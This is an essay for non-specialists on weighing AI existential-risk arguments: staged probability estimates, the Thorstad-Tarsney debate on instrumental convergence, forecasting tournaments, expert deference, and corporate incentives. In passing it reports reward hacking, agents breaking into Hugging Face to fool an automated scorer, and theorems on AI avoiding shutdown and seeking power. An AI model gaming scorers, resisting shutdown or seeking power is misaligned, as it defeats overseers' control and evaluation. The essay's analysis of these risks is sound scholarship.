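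His objection is weaker as a rule against the whole method. The probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities, and some outcomes do need many things to happen. Yudkowsky's other example was a post by Jeff Kaufman on whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky accused him of failing to use conditional probabilities. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quoted a footnote from the original post saying that he had used them. A reader can see that Kaufman was right about this without knowing anything about cryonics. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. Multiplying the estimates for each step works fairly well there, and much better than guessing the total. In a discussion on Kaufman's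 Facebook page, a participant in an earlier forecasting tournament remembered its best forecasters using the method all the time.

People can also use stages to make a catastrophe look likely. Suppose that humanity must get six things right to survive, and has a 90 percent chance with each. The chance of survival is then 53 percent and the chance of doom 47 percent, even though every individual step looks safe. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers to divide the problem up in roughly this way. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought its 5 percent estimate much too low. An outsider who is given either kind of list should also ask for an estimate based on the other kind. If someone puts the risk at 5 percent when counting what must go wrong and 40 percent when counting what must go right, neither figure deserves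 much weight.

### Thorstad's objection and Tarsney's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad is more interested in whether the premises have any support than in how to multiply their probabilities. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's steps 3 and 4. It is the claim that some things, such as money or staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek them. Power seems to be one of these things.

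Thorstad argues that people who use this idea move too quickly between three claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. The second is that the agent will therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third, much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

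One defence of the strong claim is that training often gives AI systems the wrong goals. A system rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but points out that the systems were very simple and showed nothing close to a desire to rule the world. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

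That answer is weak evidence, because a model can state the right reasons in a chat and still act differently as an agent. In 2026, agents much more recent than GPT-4o broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automated scorer. But Thorstad can fairly say that cheating on a test is a long way from trying to disempower everyone.

The other defence is a mathematical proof. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent might reach, the agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown leaves it only one state. Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown and a room with three other states, and will stay for good in whichever state it likes best. If its preferences are random, its favourite of the four will be in the room three times out of four, so it will usually avoid shutdown.

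Thorstad replies by imagining that developers replace the single shutdown state with many harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and the room still has three, an agent with random values will prefer a Dreamland state 12 times out of 15. Nobody believes developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. The alternative is that a sophisticated agent would see that all 12 states amount to being shut down, in which case counting states does not predict what it will do. Thorstad also objects that developers don't choose an agent's values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decently raised person likely to harm her.

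The best reply is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, and assumes an agent that always chooses whatever best serves its goals on average. He proves that if we know nothing about those goals, the agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power, under several precise versions of his definition. Unlike Turner's theorem, his results don't depend on a particular kind of reward or environment.

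Tarsney also proves that this has limits, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome mainly wants to be able to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make its few favourites more likely. Nobody can predict what an agent will choose between such options without knowing which kind it is. The results are most useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the agent wants. They are of little use for an agent in a world like the present one, where many others hold power and seeking more is risky.

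This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody had a general argument for power-seeking, but it does not answer the old lady example. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and that he is unsure how much weight the argument deserves. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't discuss Tarsney's theorems. An outsider using Goldman's method could not name a winner, because each philosopher has left the other's best point unanswered.

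The outsider can still work out how much the dispute affects the risk estimate. If Thorstad persuaded someone to lower both step 3 and step 4 to 10 percent, Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1 to 0.2 percent. But a claim isn't necessarily improbable because an argument for it fails. Tarsney notes that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad thinks the level of international concern calls for a correspondingly strong argument, but a regulator might act on a 0.2 percent risk if the precaution was cheap.

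### What happened when the two sides argued

If good arguments could settle the matter, people who spent months exchanging them should have moved closer together. The XPT tested this in 2022 by paying participants for persuading others as well as for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. On AI they differed by more:

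| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Arguments about how AI systems acquire goals can't explain that correlation. Each person's estimate probably depends partly on a general sense of how fragile the world is, which an outsider who reads only the arguments about AI will miss.

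The tournament was an imperfect test of persuasion. Several participants complained afterwards that they had argued in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One remembered that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, some of whom were concerned about AI, while the others, mainly superforecasters, were sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The participants looked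 for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, so that they could say in advance how each answer would change their estimates.

Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. From the participants' own forecasts, the institute expected a top crux like this to close about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. So even people who had looked hard for evidence that might bring them together expected to disagree almost as much in 2030.

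The two groups were much closer when asked whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40. So the sceptics did see a serious risk from AI, despite their 0.12 percent estimate, but to a large extent they expected any disaster to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe. A funder who knew only the estimates for 2100 would think the sceptics saw almost nothing to work on.

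Stubbornness may explain some of these results, but people can also understand each other's arguments and still weigh them differently. Either way, an outsider who is convinced after a weekend of reading both sides has reason to doubt that conviction, because informed people read the same arguments for weeks and their estimates still differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

### How the wording changes the answer

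Some of the estimates also depend on the format of the question. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the institute asked some people for the risk of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. According to comments on the institute's announcement, the estimates given as odds were about a million times lower, a large enough difference to turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. The examples in the question may have caused some of the difference, because the odds version mentioned many very unlikely events. But people with firm beliefs about the risk would not have given such different answers to the two versions.

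A member of the institute's staff thought that the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to how the question was asked, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38 percent for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

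Wording affects the dates AI researchers forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 17 years away. They asked others how likely this was within a given number of years, and those answers implied 34 years. The same survey produced the 69-year gap between automating every task and automating every occupation. Slow adoption by employers should not explain that gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility rather than adoption, though some may have ignored the instruction.

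Anyone who commissions an estimate can check whether it is stable by asking for it both as a percentage and as a "1 in X" chance. A person who says "2 percent" and later "1 in 10,000" doesn't have a stable estimate, and the legislator should find that out before quoting either figure.

### Checks for a non-specialist

A non-specialist can start by checking whether an organization has written down its premises and given each a probability. Carlsmith did, so readers can replace his 65 percent for step 1 with their own forecast, as he invites them to. If an organization says only that the risk is "significant" or "negligible", the reader might ask which of Carlsmith's steps it accepts.

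An outsider can next look for a named crux and for how much its answer would change the organization's estimate. The size of the change matters because, as the 2023 collaboration shows, a question can sound decisive and still be worth only one point out of 20.

Objections are easier to judge when the critic is good and the exchange is public. Carlsmith published reviews from people who thought his figure was much too high or much too low, and he replied to some of them. It's worth checking whether a reply deals with the actual objection or with a similar but weaker one. Tarsney's theorems are a strong answer on whether power is useful for most goals, but citing them doesn't answer an objection about whether trained systems will have dangerous goals.

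These checks measure how open an argument is to correction, so an organization could pass every one and still be wrong. They also favour people with the time and training to write long reports. Yudkowsky's refusal to multiply the probabilities of separate stages doesn't make MIRI's warning less likely to be true, but it does make it harder for an outsider to find the point of disagreement.

Finally, the reader should check whether the organization has said in advance what would change its mind. Before Kaufman built his cryonics model, for example, he chose the probability of success at which he would sign up to be frozen. The model gave a lower probability, and he didn't sign up.

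## When should an outsider defer to experts, and to which ones?

A legislator who doubts their own assessment of the arguments could instead defer to people who know more. For AI risk, it is hard to decide who those people are, because AI researchers, safety specialists, forecasters and historians of technology each know only part of what matters. Agreement among them is also often weaker evidence than it seems.

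### The case for deference

Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should almost always set aside their own impression of the arguments and defer to what an idealised consensus of experts would believe. He thinks they should give their own view no more weight than that of any one peer, meaning someone just as likely to judge the question correctly.

In Lewis's simplest example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about one of them. Adam is 80 percent sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60 percent, because he has no reason to trust one of them more than the other. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60 percent too. Adam finds the shape of the leaves convincing, but he already used it to reach 80 percent, so he would be counting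 it twice if he moved back towards 80 because of it.

Averaging more people's guesses reduces the error further. If their errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of the average is one person's error divided by the square root of the number of people, so the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. When others know far more than Adam does, he should give up his own view entirely, like the owner of a sundial who can also see an atomic clock, in Lewis's comparison.

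People often resist deferring to experts because they think they have found a decisive point that the experts missed. Lewis's example is a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. A poll of 38 economic experts in the United States found them fairly evenly divided on this, though all of them presumably know the introductory argument. Likewise, a legislator who thinks an off switch would eliminate the danger from AI should assume that the people who worry about that danger already know of the idea.

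Lewis's rule for a field whose experts disagree is to have little confidence in any answer. On AI risk, that rules out both treating doom as nearly certain and dismissing it outright, but leaves a very wide range of views in between.

### The case against making it a rule

Yudkowsky attacks this kind of reasoning in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), arguing that the deference experts deserve depends on what happens when they are wrong. Anyone who spots an error in the price of a major company's shares can make a lot of money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price, so Yudkowsky doesn't second-guess short-term share prices. The Bank of Japan is different because a single committee sets its policy. Its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, and an outsider who sees their mistake can neither correct it nor profit from it.

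Yudkowsky sided with economics bloggers who said the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Under new leadership, the bank set out to double the money supply, and Japan's economy grew by 2.3 percent after a period of decline. He calls the example "cherry-picked", and growth after a change of policy doesn't prove the policy caused it. But the example shows how an outsider could reasonably doubt an eminent institution.

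He makes a similar point about AI. Before 2015, almost nobody in universities worked on how to give AI systems safe goals. A modest person might have concluded that there was no useful work to do, since academics would otherwise be doing it. The field's later growth suggests this would have been a mistake.

Yudkowsky defers more to share prices than to the Bank of Japan's policy, because traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. Estimates of extinction risk are more like the bank's policy, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. By his test, a consensus among AI researchers therefore deserves only limited deference. But nobody can profit from correcting MIRI's estimate either, so poor incentives are a reason to trust everyone's estimates less, including MIRI's.

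In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky recommends deciding case by case. He argues that choosing the right side in an existing dispute between experts is much easier than making an original contribution, just as picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it. He also warns against sloppy cynicism, since someone who always finds a reason to dismiss the experts learns nothing by finding one. He once made this mistake himself when, after reading attacks on modern theoretical physics, he bet $25 that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. He lost that bet, as well as one to a friend who expected faster AI progress on certain measures than he did.

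Lewis doubts that anyone chooses these cases well enough. The best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than right. He thinks that when one of them attacks a consensus, others should become less confident in it without adopting the contrarian's view. Scott Sumner, one of the economists Yudkowsky trusted about Japan, takes a similar position. Lewis quotes him as saying that he should argue for his own theories but, if made dictator, carry out the policy most economists favour.

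Lewis suggests that people keep two probabilities, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that takes account of everyone else's. Keeping both addresses the objection that nobody would discover the experts' mistakes if everybody deferred. A foundation can pay several contrarians to pursue ideas that will probably fail, because one success may justify funding them all. A regulator who imposes one rule on a whole industry has more reason to use the probability that takes account of other people's views.

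Even someone who accepts all of Lewis's argument has to choose which experts to defer to, and Lewis admits that this can be difficult. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a vastly more powerful bomb, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew better. An outsider needed to understand something about the question to see that the physicists were the right people to ask.

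### Can an outsider recognise the experts?

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains when outsiders can identify experts without being experts themselves. Some fields produce results that anyone can judge. If a car starts after the mechanic has worked on it, the owner has evidence that the mechanic is competent. Other fields have no such test but are linked to a field that does. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work.

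A cognitive island is a field with no test that outsiders can use and no link to a field that has one. In such a field, people need expertise to recognise it in others. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. He calls a field a "cognitive swamp" if its tests are so obscure that it works almost like an island for a time, as high finance did before the mortgage crash.

On an island, small mistakes can grow. Someone with slightly wrong beliefs chooses advisers who seem sensible given those beliefs. The advisers strengthen the mistakes, which then influence the choice of the next advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and argues that careful, honest people can be caught in one. A legislator who thinks of AI as ordinary software will probably find LeCun more sensible than Yudkowsky, and will be surer of it after a year of LeCun's advice. A legislator who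 starts with the opposite assumption could become equally sure of Yudkowsky.

Outsiders can check whether people know how to build AI systems, because anyone can see whether a chatbot answers questions well. But this success is little evidence of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A reactor works only if particle physics is roughly right, whereas a chatbot can work perfectly even if MIRI's theory of superintelligence is false. Some safety research can also be tested. For example, an outsider could ask a team that claims to detect deception in AI systems to pick out the ones that another team had trained to deceive. No test yet covers whether a superintelligence would seize power or whether people could stop it, which are the last parts of the argument.

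Outsiders can test some parts of what AI risk experts claim. A legislator can choose advisers for their results on those parts before finding out how worried they are about AI. This reduces the danger of a runaway echo chamber, in which someone with mistaken views picks advisers who share and reinforce them.

### Which expertise matters?

Lewis suggests that outsiders work out for themselves which questions matter, then defer on each one to the people who know most about it. He uses space travel as an example. Astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed about how much acceleration a spacecraft needed, but the astronomers didn't know whether a rocket could produce it, so people could have made a mistake by asking them about space travel.

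Carlsmith's six steps give an outsider a list of questions, and different experts are suited to different ones. People who build AI are well placed to say what systems will soon be able to do, although researchers' forecasts of when AI would solve famous mathematics problems were decades too late. Safety researchers know most about whether training gives systems unintended goals. Economists and political scientists may be better judges of whether companies would release a dangerous system anyway, and people who study wars and epidemics may know more about whether governments would contain the damage. Superforecasters have shown good judgement across many subjects, but their forecasts about AI were less accurate than the specialists'.

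Fisher and Severini want to include philosophers of history and technology and political theorists as well, partly to help judge whether technological progress tends to accelerate, continue steadily or slow down. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who started from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, because new ideas are becoming harder to find.

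Scholars who study the past have no tested record on AI either, and Fisher and Severini blame universities for neglecting such long-run questions. The historical evidence also has an important gap, because no technology before AI did much of the research needed to improve itself.

### How worried are AI researchers?

Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey there is of AI researchers' views on the risk, in October 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They asked about extinction in several ways. In the first question below, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

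| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of such machines is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68 percent of respondents, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

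The second and fourth rows show why 5 percent is not a precise measurement. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the wording probably caused much of the difference.

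Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the survey. But the invitations described the subject vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and checks found no large bias in who responded. The survey is therefore good evidence that concern about extinction was common among AI researchers in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about how large the risk is because, as Grace and colleagues point out, the respondents are not known to be unusually good at forecasting.

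### Does knowledge make people worry?

If the experts who know most about AI safety are also the most worried, an outsider might want to give their estimates extra weight. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with statements about risk. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

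Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is central to arguments like Carlsmith's. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

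Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is plausible, since an argument can't persuade someone who has never heard it. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its dangers. Lewis gives a parallel from philosophy, where most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion believe in God. Perhaps the arguments convinced them, but believers also have more reason to enter that field.

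Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that AI risk is overstated, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample may have produced much of the correlation, because they tend both to know the terms and to worry about AI risk. About half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, including some who didn't know the vocabulary.

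Grace and colleagues found a modest difference in the same direction, with a median extinction risk of 9 percent among respondents who had thought a lot about the issue and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. Elsewhere they report a much larger gap, with 71 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. But they also report a median of 5 percent for both groups on that question, which is impossible if 71 percent of one group answered above 10 percent. The smaller difference is safer to use, though Grace and colleagues say that even this kind of link may exist because worried people think about the subject more.

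Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too weak to distinguish from chance. This counts slightly against the idea that knowledge raises concern, as does the XPT, where months of argument changed few minds. But reading for a few minutes is very different from studying for years, and only 87 people got past the reading stage.

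A better experiment would compare students who took a full course on AI safety with applicants who lost a lottery for places. Until someone runs one, an outsider can look for people whose views changed as they learned more. A safety researcher who began as a sceptic, or one who began worried and became less so, did not simply choose a field that suited their existing opinion.

### How much is agreement worth?

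Lewis's square-root rule assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If they all learned from the same source, an error in that source will appear in everyone's answer, and averaging won't remove it. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, is 0 if knowing one expert's mistake doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they all make the same mistake.

For n equally accurate experts, each pair of whom has the same correlation ρ, the average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

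effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9

So 20 experts count as about two. Adding more of them barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 20 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
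| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If all the experts are equally accurate individually, a policymaker should consult three independent ones rather than 1,000 whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Experts can agree without having correlated errors. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they are all right, so their agreement is no reason for suspicion. Measuring ρ, the correlation between experts' errors, requires comparing many forecasts with what happened, which is possible for benchmarks but not for extinction. For risk estimates, an outsider can only guess at ρ by asking how people reached their views.

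Open letters give an outsider limited evidence of expert opinion. The 2023 statement on extinction showed that prominent scientists take the danger seriously, which was worth knowing, but another hundred signatures would add little. The researchers who signed it endorsed one sentence that someone else had written, and many may have learned the arguments from the same few books and colleagues. The list of signatures also omits everyone who read the statement and declined to sign. A survey gives a better picture of opinion because it also counts the people who disagree.

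Communities whose members defer to the same few people have a similar problem, and modesty can make it worse. Suppose a third person, Charlie, looks at Adam and Beatrice's tree and, like Beatrice, is 40 percent sure that it is an oak. The average of the three independent views is about 53 percent. But if Beatrice has already deferred halfway to Adam and announces 60 percent, Charlie will average 80, 60 and 40 and get 60 percent, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. In a community of hundreds, one confident person's view could count many times over without anyone noticing, which is one reason Garfinkel's worry about deference to Yudkowsky matters. Lewis suggests that people tell others what they thought before they deferred. A foundation could ask its advisers privately for those estimates before they meet.

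The remedy works only if people are willing to listen to outsiders. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes a bubble, which leaves out other voices, perhaps by accident, from an echo chamber, whose members exclude and discredit them. Inviting a few sceptics may be enough for a funder in a bubble, but it may change nothing in an echo chamber, where members have already learned to distrust them. Field observes that online arguments about AI risk have become tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" that make it easier to dismiss people without answering them.

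The most extreme case of apparent agreement is among AI models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of Grace and colleagues' extinction questions. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the middle 90 percent of human researchers. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers.

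Kauk concludes that the 241 models' answers are not independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same text, probably including the survey itself, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating them as 241 independent experts would make their average seem accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, they count as only about 1.1 independent experts.

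Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same estimate but a higher upper limit. Kauk considers whether capable models have begun to understand what they can do, but says the results don't show it. Newer models' estimates were also closer together, which could equally come from shared training data. A policymaker who has already accounted for the researchers' survey should therefore give the models' 10 percent almost no additional weight.

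## How should an organization's interests change the weight of its claims?

Even experts who reached their views independently may gain something from holding them. Company leaders sell AI, safety groups raise money to prevent AI disasters, and some people who oppose regulation have invested in AI. Such an interest makes a claim weaker evidence, but it can't show that the claim is false. Critics often go too far and dismiss their opponents altogether because of their opponents' motives.

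### How an interest weakens a claim

Suppose a source gains from alarm. It would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The likelihood ratio of its warning is:

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Another source loses money or allies whenever it warns, so it keeps quiet about many real dangers. It would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not:

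0.5 / 0.05 = 10

The warning goes against the source's own interests. It is strong evidence because the source hardly ever warns when there is no danger, even though it also fails to warn about half of the real dangers.

The same figures determine how much to learn from silence. The table shows where a legislator who starts at 10 percent should end up.

| Source | After a warning | After no warning |
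|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 14% | 2.7% |
| Loses by warning | 53% | 5.5% |

A warning from a source that gains by warning still raises the legislator's estimate of the danger a little. It would lower the estimate only if the source were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was one, which is hard to believe of any organization. Silence from that source is more informative than its warning. If a group that campaigns against AI examined a new model and found nothing to complain about, the legislator should be considerably less worried.

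### How much sponsors matter in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of a sponsor's interest. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results for a treatment's effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. They did no worse on the standard checks of study design, and better on blinding (concealing who received which treatment), so a reader who checked only the methods would not have noticed a problem.

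The gap was larger in the cancer drug research that Goldman cites, where company-sponsored reports were about 1.5 times as likely as nonprofit-sponsored ones to reach a neutral or favourable conclusion.

These ratios don't show how far to discount a favourable study. If independent trials reached a favourable conclusion about 60 percent of drugs that work and 20 percent of drugs that don't, the likelihood ratio would be 3. If industry sponsorship multiplied both figures by 1.34, they would become about 80 and 27 percent, and the ratio would still be 3. A discount is justified only if sponsorship increases false favourable conclusions by a larger factor than true ones. Lundh and colleagues could not measure that because nobody has a separate list of which drugs work.

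Unfavourable conclusions would become stronger evidence. In the same example, an unfavourable conclusion from an independent trial supports the view that the drug fails, with a ratio of 80 to 40, or 2 to 1. For one from a company's trial, the ratio is about 73 to 20, or 3.7 to 1.

The comparison between medicine and AI holds best for tests of particular models, where someone could compare evaluations that a company arranged with independent ones of the same system. It is much weaker for estimates of extinction risk. Medicine has thousands of trials, enough for a sponsor's influence to show up in the averages. A drug company also nearly always wants the same result, whereas an AI company may want to sound alarming to one audience and safe to another. Finally, the medical studies use nonprofit research as the neutral baseline, but many nonprofits that study AI risk have donors who already believe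 the risk is high.

### Are the companies' warnings a corporate plot?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three accusations against companies that warn about their own products. One is that the warnings are hype, meant to suggest that an AI able to kill everyone must also be good at office work. Another is that they distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that the companies want regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, and are pursuing it by persuading governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI. Alexander thinks all three accusations are clearly false.

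Alexander's first argument is that experts with no stake in these companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The survey is good evidence that the fear did not originate with the companies' marketing. But a legislator who already knows from the survey that other researchers share the fear learns little more when a chief executive agrees.

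Alexander's second argument is about dates. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

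Amodei could not have invented this fear to promote a company he had not yet founded. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepts that such warnings are sincere, but he adds in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. Someone convinced that AI will be enormously powerful has a reason both to fear it and to start an AI company, so we would expect the warnings to predate the company whether or not the conviction is correct.

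Sincerity does not rule out capture either. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited both people who thought drinking was wrong and people who sold liquor illegally. Similarly, a company can believe in the danger of AI and still favour rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone, since one doesn't exclude the other.

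Alexander also argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events since September give this some support. Alarm about AI led Senator Sanders to propose banning superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI far more than a licensing rule would help them. But companies sometimes misjudge politics, so the bad result doesn't prove there was no plot.

According to Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), fear of superintelligence is making the industry less transparent and more concentrated. That could happen without anyone planning it. Such an effect would be a good reason to write regulations differently, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

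A legislator who can't decide whether Amodei gains or loses by warning can average the two cases. Suppose they are equally likely, with the probabilities used earlier. He would then warn with probability 0.7 if the danger were real and 0.325 if it were not:

0.7 / 0.325 ≈ 2.2

This would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 19 percent. That is much closer to the effect of the self-interested warning than to that of the costly one, because nearly all the false alarms come from the case in which he profits.

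The details of a company's requests may help settle the question. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a limit would restrain Anthropic, which was improving its own models about twice as fast as before, but it might also stop rivals from catching up. Asking for rules that bind Anthropic more tightly than its competitors would be much clearer evidence of good faith.

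### The incentive to reassure

Companies that warn about AI also have reasons to make their own systems look safe. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

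The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the company was to the line and how unsure it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then.

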